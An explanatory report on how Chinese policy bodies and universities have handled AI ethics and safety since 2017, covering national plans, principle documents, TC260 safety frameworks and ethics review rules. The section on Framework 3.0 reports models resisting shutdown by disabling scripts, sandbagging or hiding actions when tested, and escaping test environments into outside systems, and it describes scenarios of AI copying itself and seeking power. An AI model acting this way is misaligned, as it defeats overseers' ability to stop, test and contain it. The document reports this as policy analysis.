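# AI ethics and safety in Chinese universities and policy institutes since 2017

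## The 2017 national AI plan and the bodies that carry it out

AI ethics and AI safety became organised fields of work in Chinese universities and policy institutes (bodies that research policy for government) only after 2017. Since then, people in these institutions have drawn up principles, founded research centres, started courses and begun to test AI models for severe risks. Accounts usually start with the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, published on 20 July 2017. Its main aim was to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and most of its text concerns research, industry and defence. The passages on ethics, law and risk are short, but they set target dates and gave institutions across the country an official reason to take up the subject.

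Earlier policy offered little of this. In *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence*, Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2020) review the national documents of 2013 to 2016 and find that they treated AI as one useful technology among many. A partial exception is a plan of May 2016, available in English as CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, which was about AI itself but aimed at new businesses and economic growth. In March of that year, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol while more than 280 million people in China watched. Two government insiders later called the match a "Sputnik moment".

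Committees, published principles and centres devoted to AI ethics came later still. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report from a Berlin institute for China studies, dates the government's stated intention to deal with AI ethics to the 2017 plan. Danit Gal, in an essay for the innovation foundation Nesta, found three sets of ethics principles with government backing, all from May and June 2019. When Gal wrote, the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence was still discussing whether to have an ethics committee. Some companies had worked earlier on technical problems such as privacy in machine learning, and individual scholars may well have written about robots before any ministry took an interest.

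### What the plan asked for

The State Council set three deadlines. By 2020 China was to have initial ethical norms and regulations in some areas of AI. By 2025 it was to have the beginnings of a full system of AI laws, ethical norms and policies, along with the ability to assess and control AI's *anquan*, a word that covers both safety and security. By 2030 the system was to be more complete. The State Council also set targets for the core AI industry of 150 billion, 400 billion and 1 trillion yuan for the same dates, but it attached no measures to the ethical goals.

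DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the English version most foreign analysts use, gives the details in a late chapter on "guarantee measures". There the State Council called for research on civil and criminal liability, privacy and property, and for a way to trace what an AI system did and hold someone accountable. It wanted early rules for self-driving cars and service robots so that companies could put the technology to use quickly. It also wanted an ethical framework for human-machine collaboration and a code of conduct for AI product designers. China would also join in the global governance of AI and study shared problems, including "robot alienation", which the plan does not explain.

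A separate passage on supervision opens with national security and state secrets, then turns to jobs as the near-term concern and social ethics as the long-term one. Regulators were to hold designers accountable and supervise how people use the products, from the algorithm to its results. They were also to punish abuse of data, invasions of privacy and unethical conduct, and to build shared platforms for testing and certifying AI. The plan often uses the word "controllable", but its list of dangers covers employment, law and social ethics, privacy and international relations. The list does not include loss of control, meaning people no longer being able to correct or stop a very capable system, unless "robot alienation" was meant to cover it.

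The State Council wanted universities to set up AI degrees and AI schools, offer more postgraduate places, and create courses that combine AI with other disciplines. It named seven such disciplines, including mathematics, sociology and law. Philosophy was not among them, and the passage does not mention ethics. In April 2018 the Ministry of Education's *高等学校人工智能创新行动计划* (2018), an action plan for AI innovation in higher education, passed the task on to the universities. The national plan does call for research and rules on ethics, but it contains no instruction to teach it.

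Roberts and colleagues describe the plan as a "wish list" with strong incentives attached. Provincial officials and companies could pick the items that suited them, and money and promotion tended to follow. That helps explain why so many institutions moved at once without detailed direction. It also makes it hard to judge whether China met the 2025 deadline. The target was only to "initially establish" a system of laws and norms, and on a generous reading China did. It has binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, but no single AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, describes a regime built from separate measures for separate technologies. In 2025 the newsletter AI Safety in China took the legislative plans as a sign that China was in no hurry to pass a general law.

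### Who does what

The **State Council** stands above the ministries, issues the major national plans and would have to send any AI law to the legislature. It gave the daily work on the 2017 plan to a new office inside the **Ministry of Science and Technology**, which funds research and probably wrote most of the plan. In 2019 that office set up an expert committee on AI governance, with members from universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies, according to the notice that published the committee's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (Governance Principles). Matt Sheehan explains in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 map of the bureaucracy, that since a reorganisation in 2023 the ministry has also served as the office of a Communist Party commission on science, and now advises leaders more than it regulates.

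The regulator is the **Cyberspace Administration of China**, which sits under a Party commission and began by controlling online content. It drafted most of the binding AI rules and runs the system under which companies register and test their models before release. **TC260**, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, sits under it and writes the technical standards companies use to comply. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body.

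The **Ministry of Industry and Information Technology** oversees industrial uses of AI and their standards, and does much of the technical work behind the Cyberspace Administration's rules. It acted early on the 2017 plan, with an action plan to 2020 that includes concrete metrics for progress (DigiChina's *Translation*, 2018). The **Chinese Academy of Sciences** is a research organisation under the State Council that has its own institutes but no power to regulate. Its Institute of Automation led a project on how humans and AI relate and who should be liable for harm.

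Sheehan notes that the Party holds the real political power in state organisations, partly through committees inside them. In public universities, the Higher Education Law places the president under the leadership of the Party committee, which decides on new internal units and who will head them. An AI ethics centre at such a university therefore needs the committee's consent to exist, but the committee did not necessarily choose its research questions. MERICS warns against treating all academic work on AI ethics as an instrument of the state, and finds real differences in what scholars pursue.

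Scholars have a recognised way to influence policy. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) describes a "policy funnel" with four layers: real-world events, the ideology of Xi Jinping and the Party, a "world of ideas" in which academics, journalists and companies argue, and the bureaucracies that write the rules. Proposals move back and forth between the layers. Few people in the "world of ideas" would contradict a stated wish of Xi's, but Sheehan found debate on AI rules unusually open because the problems were new and technical and ministries had few established interests to defend. When the Cyberspace Administration drafts a rule, it often borrows experts from institutes under other ministries.

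### *Lunli*, *zhili* and *anquan*

*Lunli* (伦理) is the usual Chinese word for ethics. Its first character refers to ordered relationships between people, and its second to pattern or principle. The plan uses *lunli* both for norms that officials are to write and for something that already exists in society and that AI might damage. English readers can miss this because DigiChina's translation sometimes renders *lunli* as "theory". The State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) warns of a shock to law and social ethics, but the translation refers to an impact on "legal and social theories", and near the end it changes ethical challenges to "theoretical" ones. This is probably a slip, since the word for theory, *lilun* (理论), looks and sounds like *lunli* reversed. As a result, a search for "ethics" in the English text will undercount the plan's references to it.

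*Zhili* (治理), or governance, can refer either to governing with AI or to governing AI itself. In the plan's domestic chapters it mostly means using AI to govern society, through smarter courts, city management and public administration. In discussing the world as a whole, the plan also refers to the global governance of AI. By 2019 the ministry's expert committee was using "AI governance" to mean governing AI within China too. The older sense remained in use, and a Chinese institute for "intelligent governance" may study either.

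The hardest word in the plan to translate is *anquan* (安全), which can mean either "safety" or "security". The 2025 target includes the phrase 形成人工智能安全评估和管控能力. DigiChina's translators wrote that China would form "AI security assessment and control capabilities", while the Foundation for Law and International Affairs, in *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), wrote "artificial intelligence safety assessment and control capabilities". "Safety" seems to describe engineers testing whether a system fails or hurts people, which is close to the work of what other countries later called AI safety institutes. "Security" suggests officials guarding the state against attack, leaks and unrest. The plan's passage on supervision also allows both readings, since it covers state secrets, cybersecurity, jobs and product testing under one heading.

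The compound in which *anquan* appears often shows whether it means "safety" or "security". *Guojia anquan* is national or state security, which Decoding China's *Security*, a dictionary entry on official usage, explains as above all the protection of Party rule. *Shipin anquan* is food safety. But *rengong zhineng anquan* (AI *anquan*) has no settled English equivalent, and translators have used both words. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a leading think tank's white paper has "security" in its title. CSET's translation of a draft national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, has "safety", although the translator's note explains that the draft mainly concerns content the Party objects to, from pornography to criticism of its monopoly on power.

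Analysts disagree about what *anquan* is coming to mean in AI policy. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) examines a clause on AI *anquan* in a major Party decision of July 2024. The clause appears in a subsection on public safety, after food, drugs and biological hazards, while online content has its own section elsewhere. Sheehan concludes that Party leaders had large-scale dangers to the public in mind, though which ones remained unclear. Alex Colville of the China Media Project points instead to standards issued in 2025, which require developers to test chatbots with at least 2,000 questions. The questions are based on a list of 31 risks that starts with violations of "core socialist values". Each interpretation fits the document it draws on. Colville's evidence better shows what a company had to do to release a chatbot in 2025, while Sheehan's better shows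 what the leadership was starting to worry about. The gap has since narrowed somewhat, because a risk framework that TC260 helped to publish in September 2025 gives loss of control a prominent place.

### Reading the evidence

An official text is evidence of what its issuer intended and permitted. Its weight depends on who issued it, and a decision of the Party's Central Committee outranks a ministry's norms or an expert committee's advice. Drafts can change substantially before adoption. The final generative AI rules of 2023 were much less restrictive than the version published for comment. Familiar terms can also have unfamiliar meanings. MERICS cautions that "human rights" in the 2019 principles does not signal liberal democratic values, and that "societal security" there implies stability as the Party defines it. Official texts also omit some important facts. According to Sheehan, after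 ChatGPT appeared, leaders asked the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, to coordinate AI policy across ministries but never announced it.

Sheehan argues that foreign readers tend to misread Chinese rules, either dismissing them as something the Party can ignore or using them merely to support arguments about rivalry with China. He found no sign that Xi had managed the early AI regulations in detail, and traced many provisions to scholars and think tanks, so it is also a mistake to credit every decision to Xi.

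Institutional records, such as a founding notice or a list of members, show that a body exists, and sometimes little more. The facial recognition company Megvii announced an AI ethics committee, but one of its listed foreign members said, either publicly or to MERICS's researchers, that he never joined. A course catalogue lists what a university offers but does not show what students learn. Philosophical essays are good evidence of their authors' reasoning but not of officials' beliefs. Survey results depend on who answered and how the question was worded, and in China also on what people feel free to say. Technical papers can be checked most directly, because other researchers can repeat the tests, but a paper about a danger does not show that any company has changed its models. Joint statements from international meetings show what the participants were willing to sign.

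None of these shows influence by itself. That requires evidence tracing an idea to a decision, which exists in a few cases. Sheehan traced the term "deep synthesis" from the technology company Tencent, which promoted it as a milder name for deepfakes, to the title of the 2022 regulation. Similar wording alone is weaker evidence. The ministry's expert committee wrote in 2021 that AI should always remain under human control, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 uses nearly the same words. The committee may have been the source, but the idea was also common in the international debate by then.

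## What the principle documents of 2019 to 2026 say

Principle documents are published lists of values or duties for AI that usually carry no penalties. Most Chinese ones include some version of the idea in the committee's 2021 phrase about human control, though the wording changed considerably between 2019 and 2026. According to MERICS, a 2018 white paper from a government standards institute recommended three ethical considerations for AI: "human interest", "liability" and "consistency of rights and responsibilities". Four groups wrote fuller lists in 2019.

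### The lists of 2019

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute supported by the science ministry and the city government, released the **Beijing AI Principles** on 25 May 2019 together with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league. The fifteen short principles are not binding, even on the institutions that issued them. Seven are for people who develop AI, three for those who use it and five for those who govern it. Developers should respect human "privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights", and everyone should avoid a "malicious AI race". The principle headed "Control Risks" lists controllability as one of several engineering qualities, alongside maturity, robustness and reliability. The last principle recommends continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, which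 would match people at most intellectual tasks, and of superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

Six days later the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance circulated a draft **Joint Pledge on AI Industry Self-Discipline**. The alliance is an association of universities and technology companies led by the industry ministry's main think tank. Under the pledge, companies were to promise fairness, privacy, transparency and clear lines of responsibility. Its clause on control is more practical than the Beijing one. People had to be able to supervise a system and take over from it promptly, to avoid the harm of *shikong* (失控), or loss of control. The drafters probably had in mind cases such as a self-driving car that stops responding to its driver, but officials later used the same word for much larger dangers. The pledge set no penalty for companies that broke it.

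On 17 June 2019 the science ministry's expert committee published its **Governance Principles**, which MERICS in 2021 called the most official formulation of China's approach to AI ethics. The committee's members included Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and executives from the online retailer JD.com and from Megvii. Its eight principles are for everyone who develops, uses or manages AI. The fifth, "safe and controllable" (安全可控), asks developers to keep improving the transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability of their systems, and to "gradually" make them open to audit and supervision. It does not require that people be able to take over from a system or switch it off, so it demands less on this point than the industry alliance had. The eighth, on "agile governance", calls for research into the risks of more advanced AI. The ministry's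 backing gave the text standing, but the principles were not binding.

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who headed a centre for international security at Tsinghua, wrote for governments. Her 2019 essay on AI and international relations set out six principles: well-being, security, sharing, peace, the rule of law and cooperation. She wrote that AI must not harm people and that its makers should ensure it is controllable. Fu gave war more attention than the other drafters. She wanted states to prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons and to use AI in keeping with the UN Charter, including its rule against interfering in other countries' internal affairs. She had no power to commit the government, although the non-interference rule matches long-standing Chinese foreign policy.

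The three lists of May and June had overlapping contributors. Zeng ran the Beijing academy's centre for AI ethics, sat on the ministry's committee and, according to MERICS, took a leading role in drafting several of the main documents. Companies contributed directly or indirectly to all three lists. Words such as "harmony" (a Confucian ideal and also a political slogan) may recur from one list to the next only because the same people helped write them.

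### The Ethical Norms of 2021

On 25 September 2021 the ministry's committee issued the **Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence**. They are longer and more practical than its 2019 principles, with six basic requirements and eighteen norms for people who manage, research, supply or use AI. Under the norms, researchers should check their data and guard against bias. Suppliers should tell users what a product does and what its limits are, and have an emergency plan. Users should report any faults they find.

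The clause on control changed most. In 2019, "controllable" described a quality of the machine. In 2021, the committee wrote that people have the right to decide whether to accept an AI service, to leave an interaction with AI at any time, and to stop an AI system's operation at any time. The clause ends with the demand that AI "always" remain under human control (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). However, the Norms name no office where a user could complain and no penalty for a supplier who makes it hard to leave.

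One norm for managers requires those who govern AI to stay within the limits of their authority and forbids improper use of power against people's lawful rights, including privacy, freedom and dignity. As written, it covers officials as well as companies.

### The safety frameworks of 2024 to 2026

The next series of texts came from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. It published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024 to put Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice. The committee said it hoped to build consensus among governments, international organisations, companies, research institutes and individuals, but the text mostly concerns business. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes it as applying primarily to the private sector. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance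 Framework*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, describes it as non-binding guidance for developers, service providers and users.

Unlike the earlier documents, which listed values, the framework lists risks and a countermeasure for each. It divides them into risks inherent in the technology and risks that arise from its use. The drafters included a scenario near the end of the second group, under ethics, that no earlier Chinese principle document had spelled out. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, they could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The 2019 pledge had used *shikong* for a system that needs its operator to step in, whereas the danger in this scenario was that stepping in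 would no longer work.

A year later, on 15 September 2025, TC260 released version 2.0. The drafters explained that AI had progressed "beyond expectation", and *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) lists new reasoning models among the breakthroughs they meant. Jiang sees a move from a static list of risks to managing a system throughout its life. The committee kept the first version's overall structure, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from SESEC, a European standards office in China. Version 2.0 adds detail throughout and a scheme for grading risks on five levels.

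In its 2025 text, TC260 moved loss of control from the end of a list to the front of the document and added a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". It also described the scenario more specifically, with AI making a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then gathering resources, copying itself and seeking power. The Cyberspace Administration later posted an expert commentary on its website, which said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and mentioned AI "breaking loose". The text is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer read it as a roadmap that may show what TC260 will later write into technical standards. They also found growing concern in it about the misuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter.

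In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies turned part of this into guidelines for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using other software. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, interrupt and reverse an agent's improper actions, and users should keep the final say over its autonomous decisions. The listed security risks include "operational loss of control", as quoted by The Straits Times. Loss of control here again means roughly what it did in 2019, that an operator can no longer steer the machine.

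TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. The committee drafted it with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, and other institutes and companies, according to the official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface, the drafters wrote that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend", in which models improve themselves, and that people need to watch whether the technology will exceed human foresight and control. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, takes the simultaneous English edition as a sign that the authorities had Western readers in mind. Thorbecke may be right, but TC260 also supplied an English text of version 1.0.

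What version 3.0 adds on human control is mostly evidence. A boxed passage describes behaviour that "industry reports" had attributed to existing models:

- After users told them to shut down, a few models kept working by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some models recognised that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done.
- To raise their scores, models used flaws in the test environment to break out of it and intrude into real outside systems.

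The last item resembles a July 2026 incident, which Thorbecke also describes, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TC260 does not name any company or model or say who ran the tests, so the box shows what the drafters believed but is not evidence about the models.

The drafters placed these behaviours in the first group of risks, among ordinary model faults such as invented facts. The larger possibility, that AI might leave human control altogether, remains in a separate group of "derivative" risks to society. This grouping separates behaviour that engineers can test for now from possible later consequences for humanity. The principle on loss of control covers both. It singles out agents whose behaviour gets out of control, calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and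 ends with the committee's 2021 phrase verbatim. Xi had repeated the demand at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026. TC260 also proposed research on shared international guidelines for "catastrophic risks" from AI.

Other passages show how much *anquan* can cover. Under supply chains, the drafters listed "certain countries" that use export controls to cut off chips and software. This puts a foreign ban on chip sales in the same group of inherent risks as a model that resists shutdown. The drafters also criticised both closed and open models. They wrote that outsiders can hardly audit the safety rules of a closed model, and that users can strip the protections from an open one, whose maker cannot repair every copy.

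### The Governance Principles and the EU's requirements

In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission issued seven requirements for trustworthy AI, two months before the Chinese committee published its eight principles. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) compares the two lists, which look much alike when grouped by subject.

| Subject | Chinese committee, June 2019 | EU expert group, April 2019 |
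|---|---|---|
| Benefit to society | Harmony and friendliness; inclusivity and sharing | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Fair treatment | Fairness and justice | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Personal data | Respect for privacy | Privacy and data governance |
| Reliability and control | Safe and controllable | Technical robustness and safety; human agency and oversight; transparency |
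| Responsibility | Shared responsibility | Accountability |
| How to develop and regulate AI | Open collaboration; agile governance | No separate requirement |

Fung and Etienne argue that the resemblance is misleading. In their view, the Europeans wrote rules to protect individuals from known harms, in the tradition of Kant and the Enlightenment, while the Chinese committee described an ideal for society to work towards, in the tradition of Confucius. They see this difference in the wording, where the Europeans wrote that AI "must" be fair and the Chinese committee wrote that developers should eliminate prejudice "as much as possible" and "continuously improve" transparency.

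The quotations are accurate, but their grammar is weak evidence of Confucian influence. The EU requirements were also voluntary, and Chinese agencies write outright prohibitions when they draft regulations, as the Cyberspace Administration did for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. The 2019 wording may be softer only because an advisory committee was writing advice.

Fung and Etienne's argument is stronger on fairness. The Europeans wrote about people who might face discrimination over gender, ethnicity or disability. The Chinese committee wanted AI to upgrade "all industries", reduce "regional disparities" and prevent data monopolies. It also condemned bias, and it mentioned vulnerable groups, but mainly as people who need help adapting to AI. A company could satisfy one idea of fairness and fail the other, for example with a hiring program that creates jobs in a poor province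 but rejects women.

Fung and Etienne claim that the European text protects people's privacy from both companies and the state, and the Chinese text only from companies and criminals. The wording of the Chinese clause does not support this, because the committee opposed any theft, leak or illegal collection of personal information and made no exception for the government. The difference is in what the law allows the state to collect. MERICS agrees with Fung and Etienne on that point, describing data rules that restrict companies but leave the government with "nearly unrestrained power" to gather data for policing.

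Fung and Etienne's claim that China's approach is not speculative has held up poorly. They wrote that it starts from what AI is doing now and leaves aside what it might become. When they wrote, the Beijing AI Principles already had a clause on superintelligence, and the Governance Principles themselves called for research on more advanced AI. Since 2024, TC260 has published scenarios as speculative as any in the European text. The two sides also differ less on human control than they did in 2019. In 2021 the Chinese committee added a right to stop a system at any time, which is close to what the EU group meant by human agency and oversight.

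MERICS reads "human rights" and "societal security" in the Governance Principles as terms that put collective stability before individual freedom, and the Chinese text gives some support to this reading. It uses *renlei quanyi* (人类权益), the rights and interests of humankind, rather than *renquan* (人权), the usual term for human rights, so the English version makes a stronger commitment than the Chinese. "Societal security" is *shehui anquan* (社会安全), which could also mean public safety, although the Party counts it as a branch of national security. MERICS also suggests that "human-machine harmony", together with the 2017 plan's call for "public opinion guidance", may show an intention to prepare people for more monitoring by AI. This claim is weaker because it guesses at motives from two phrases in two documents.

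Other scholars see the lists as largely the same. In *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (2020), Wu, Huang and Gong report that researchers at the Beijing academy analysed more than twenty sets of AI principles and found five recurring themes: security and privacy, safety and reliability, transparency, accountability, and fairness. Wu and his co-authors conclude that researchers, practitioners and regulators around the world widely agree on these themes. Huang directed the academy, so this is partly an insider's view, but foreign reviews had similar results. Jobin and colleagues found eleven clusters of principles in 84 documents, and Fjeld and colleagues found eight themes in 36 influential ones, which they thought might be the "normative core" of AI ethics.

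Fung and Etienne cite both reviews and reply that people can accept the same principle but understand it differently. Their example of fairness supports this, and counting themes could not have revealed the difference. But they compared only one pair of documents. The documents do converge on topics, which is enough to give negotiators an agenda. The convergence is least reliable for words such as "rights" and "fairness", where the text leaves open who can demand what from whom. There may be more agreement on what control means, because a test can show whether an operator can stop a system.

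### Whether anyone acted on them

None of these texts can show that a developer changed a product because of it. The best outside evidence on the early lists is MERICS's study, which is discouraging. Baidu, Tencent and Megvii had all published their own ethics principles by 2021, and Tencent's, from 2018, already included "controllable". But few companies had turned such commitments into procedures, and some were selling the police facial recognition and tools for identifying ethnic minorities while they made their pledges. MERICS also notes that the science ministry was encouraging cities with AI pilot zones to do more on ethics, which shows official interest but not results. The study appeared before the Ethical Norms, so it cannot be used to judge whether they did any better. Separate rules later introduced some duties with enforcement, such as the requirement that certain research projects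 pass review by an ethics committee.

The frameworks have a clearer route to influence through TC260's technical standards. In an interview printed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that version 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators may follow it when they supervise AI products, which gives companies a reason to read it closely. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs' analysis of version 2.0, says the Cyberspace Administration also has a bureaucratic motive, because yearly updates can keep its influence over AI policy without a new binding law.

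When version 3.0 of the framework was released, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state television that companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would carry out spot checks. The same report, which state radio carried as 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), also cites Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, which helped draft the framework. Wang said that compliance testing still needed work and that China lacked regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of the guardrails meant to keep a model within its limits.

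## Binding ethics review and draft laws by scholars

Chinese universities' firmest duties on AI ethics come from general rules on scientific research, which also cover gene editing and animal experiments. The expert committee behind the Ethical Norms of 2021 could only advise. In March 2022 two far more powerful bodies, the General Offices of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council, issued their *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022). The offices, which send out instructions for the Party leadership and the cabinet, told institutions working in fields such as life sciences, medicine and AI to set up ethics committees and let them work independently. CSET notes in its translation that the title is a step weaker than the "Guiding Opinions" of a 2021 draft, but that draft came from the science ministry, which ranks well below the two offices.

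Under the directive, a ministry, funder or employer could, depending on the case, punish violations by stopping the project, recovering its funding, withdrawing honours, or temporarily barring the person responsible from state-funded research. Party members would also face Party discipline. The General Offices called for a list of high-risk research, a national ethics society, more ethics teaching, and work on turning important ethical norms into law.

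In 2023, the science ministry and nine other bodies, including the science committee of the Central Military Commission, issued the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which took effect on 1 December. A Party commission on science had approved the text, according to the official notice. These measures apply to every science. The industry ministry then wrote a version for AI, the *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), which it published with nine other bodies in early April 2026. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls it a "guideline" in English, but the drafters wrote most of the duties with *ying* (应), "shall". The 2023 measures still apply to anything the 2026 measures don't cover, so a university has to read the two together.

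### The review, step by step

Suppose a university team wants to build a chatbot for lonely students. The program would infer a user's mood from the conversation and adjust its tone to improve that mood. The team plans to test it on volunteers.

The team first needs a committee to apply to. In August 2025, the Chinese Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025) required a committee only of institutions "with the necessary prerequisites". The ministry dropped that condition from the final version, one of the few changes that AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) highlights. The duty is still not quite universal, because the article refers back to the 2023 measures, which require an institution that works on AI to have a committee only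 if its research touches ethically sensitive areas. Neither text defines "sensitive". A university with no committee, or an inadequate one, can turn to a "service centre", an outside review body that provincial authorities and ministries may set up.

A committee has at least seven members. They must include specialists in AI, its applications, ethics and law, as well as people of different genders and people from other institutions. The university provides the staff, office and money, and must protect the committee's independence.

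The team leader first judges whether the project needs review, using the committee's risk assessment methods. Review is compulsory for AI research and development in China that may create ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The ministries set no threshold of computing power or capability, so even a student's small project could need review, and a model's size alone does not trigger it. The chatbot needs review because it is meant to affect people's mental state. Testing it on volunteers is also research on human participants, which separately requires review under the 2023 measures.

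The application consists of a plan, a risk assessment and a signed promise to follow the rules. The plan covers the algorithm, data sources, testing methods, funding and expected users. The risk assessment includes measures for prevention and emergencies. In the 2025 draft, the ministry wanted this assessment to cover "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of the technology, but the final text mentions only the risks of its expected application. A committee may still ask for more, since the list of contents is open-ended. However, the team no longer has to work out in advance how a fraudster might use a chatbot that is good at winning trust. The change matters more for severe risks, because helping someone build a weapon or attack a network is misuse by definition.

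At least five members then meet, with the different specialties represented. They have six subjects to consider:

- **Human well-being.** The project should have scientific and social value, and its benefits should justify its risks.
- **Fairness.** The members look at how the team selected its training data and what it does to prevent discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation".
- **Control and trustworthiness.** The system should cope with unusual conditions, and users should be able to control, guide and intervene in its basic operation.
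- **Transparency.** The team should disclose the system's purpose, its logic and its possible risks, and use technical means to make it easier to explain.
- **Accountability.** Logs should make it possible to trace what happened at each stage.
- **Privacy.** The team should protect personal data from collection to use.

The 2025 draft had no separate heading for privacy. For the chatbot, privacy would probably be the hardest subject, because detailed logs help establish responsibility but would also record what lonely students confide. The members would also want to know whether a student can turn off the mood adjustment and what happens if someone mentions suicide. Because volunteers are involved, the 2023 measures also require fair recruitment, informed consent and special protection for vulnerable people.

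The item on control covers robustness and the user's ability to intervene. It does not specifically address models that resist shutdown or behave differently when tested, behaviours that TC260 described in its framework six months later. A committee could raise such behaviour under the heading of risk, but it would need members who know how to test for it.

Within 30 days of accepting an application, the committee approves the project, asks for changes and a new review, or refuses. Geopolitechs, in *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), translates the middle option as "approval after modification", which is more lenient than the Chinese. Under the 2023 measures, a decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members present. An applicant who disagrees can appeal within three working days, but only to the body that made the decision. The committee normally checks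 approved projects at least every twelve months and can suspend or end them. Two members can review projects with no more than everyday risk, and in a public emergency the review should take no more than 72 hours.

The 2023 measures also require joint research with foreigners to pass any ethics review that the partner's country prescribes. If the chatbot team had a partner in Singapore, for example, the project would have to pass any review required there as well as the Chinese one.

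### When outside experts look again

Some projects need a second review by experts from outside the institution. The 2023 measures list seven kinds, including clinical studies of brain implants, and the 2026 measures repeat the three that concern AI. These are "human-machine integration" systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social consciousness; and highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at risk.

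It is unclear whether the chatbot belongs on this list. It is meant to affect emotions, but the ministries did not define "human-machine integration" (人机融合). The phrase might cover only implants and wearable devices, or any program people come to depend on. The university's own committee decides whether a project is on the list, and a cautious committee would send the chatbot on for further review. A version built to change students' political opinions would clearly fall under the public opinion category.

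A university directly under a central ministry or Party body applies to the ministry responsible, and any other university applies to its province. The authority appoints at least five experts, none from the first committee. They examine whether the first opinion was lawful and reasonable, taking into account "the actual situation of China's S&T development", which leaves room for economic arguments. They should reply within 30 days, and approval needs the votes of two-thirds of the whole panel. The university's committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion and checks the project at least every six months.

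A project may skip the second review if it already falls under the registration or licensing rules for synthetic media, recommendation algorithms or generative AI, provided that those rules include ethical requirements. The industry ministry's science and technology department explains in *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026) that this exemption spares companies some of the burden of compliance. Many of the most widely used chatbots in China therefore probably never go before an outside ethics panel, although a laboratory prototype with few users might.

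If the team offered its chatbot to the public, the chatbot would fall under another set of rules. Since 15 July 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies have regulated services that provide "continuous emotional interaction". AI Safety in China reports that providers need a parent's consent for users under 14 and may not offer virtual partners to minors at all. The agencies first wanted a person to take over the conversation in cases such as suicidal thoughts, but they settled for requiring providers to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

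### What happens on a breach

The team would breach the 2023 measures by starting its trial before the committee has decided, because that is research without approval. It may also breach them if, after approval, it adds a feature that keeps students talking for longer, because that could go beyond the approved scope. Forging documents and interfering with a review are also breaches. Committee members are liable too if they falsify papers for an applicant, do favours or neglect their duties.

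The university investigates first. If the university or its head is under suspicion, the authority above it takes over. For a state-funded project, the funding body organises the inquiry. The 2026 measures set no fines of their own but refer to the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, so the penalty depends on which of these the team has broken. Civil and criminal law also apply where the work has caused damage or amounts to a crime. The threat of losing grants under the 2022 directive is likely to matter more to most academics than these penalties.

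### How well committees work

There is little public evidence of how many AI projects ethics committees have refused or changed, which would be the most useful figure for judging them. Institutions must register their committees on a national platform and report on their work by 31 March each year, but the measures do not require anyone to publish the reports.

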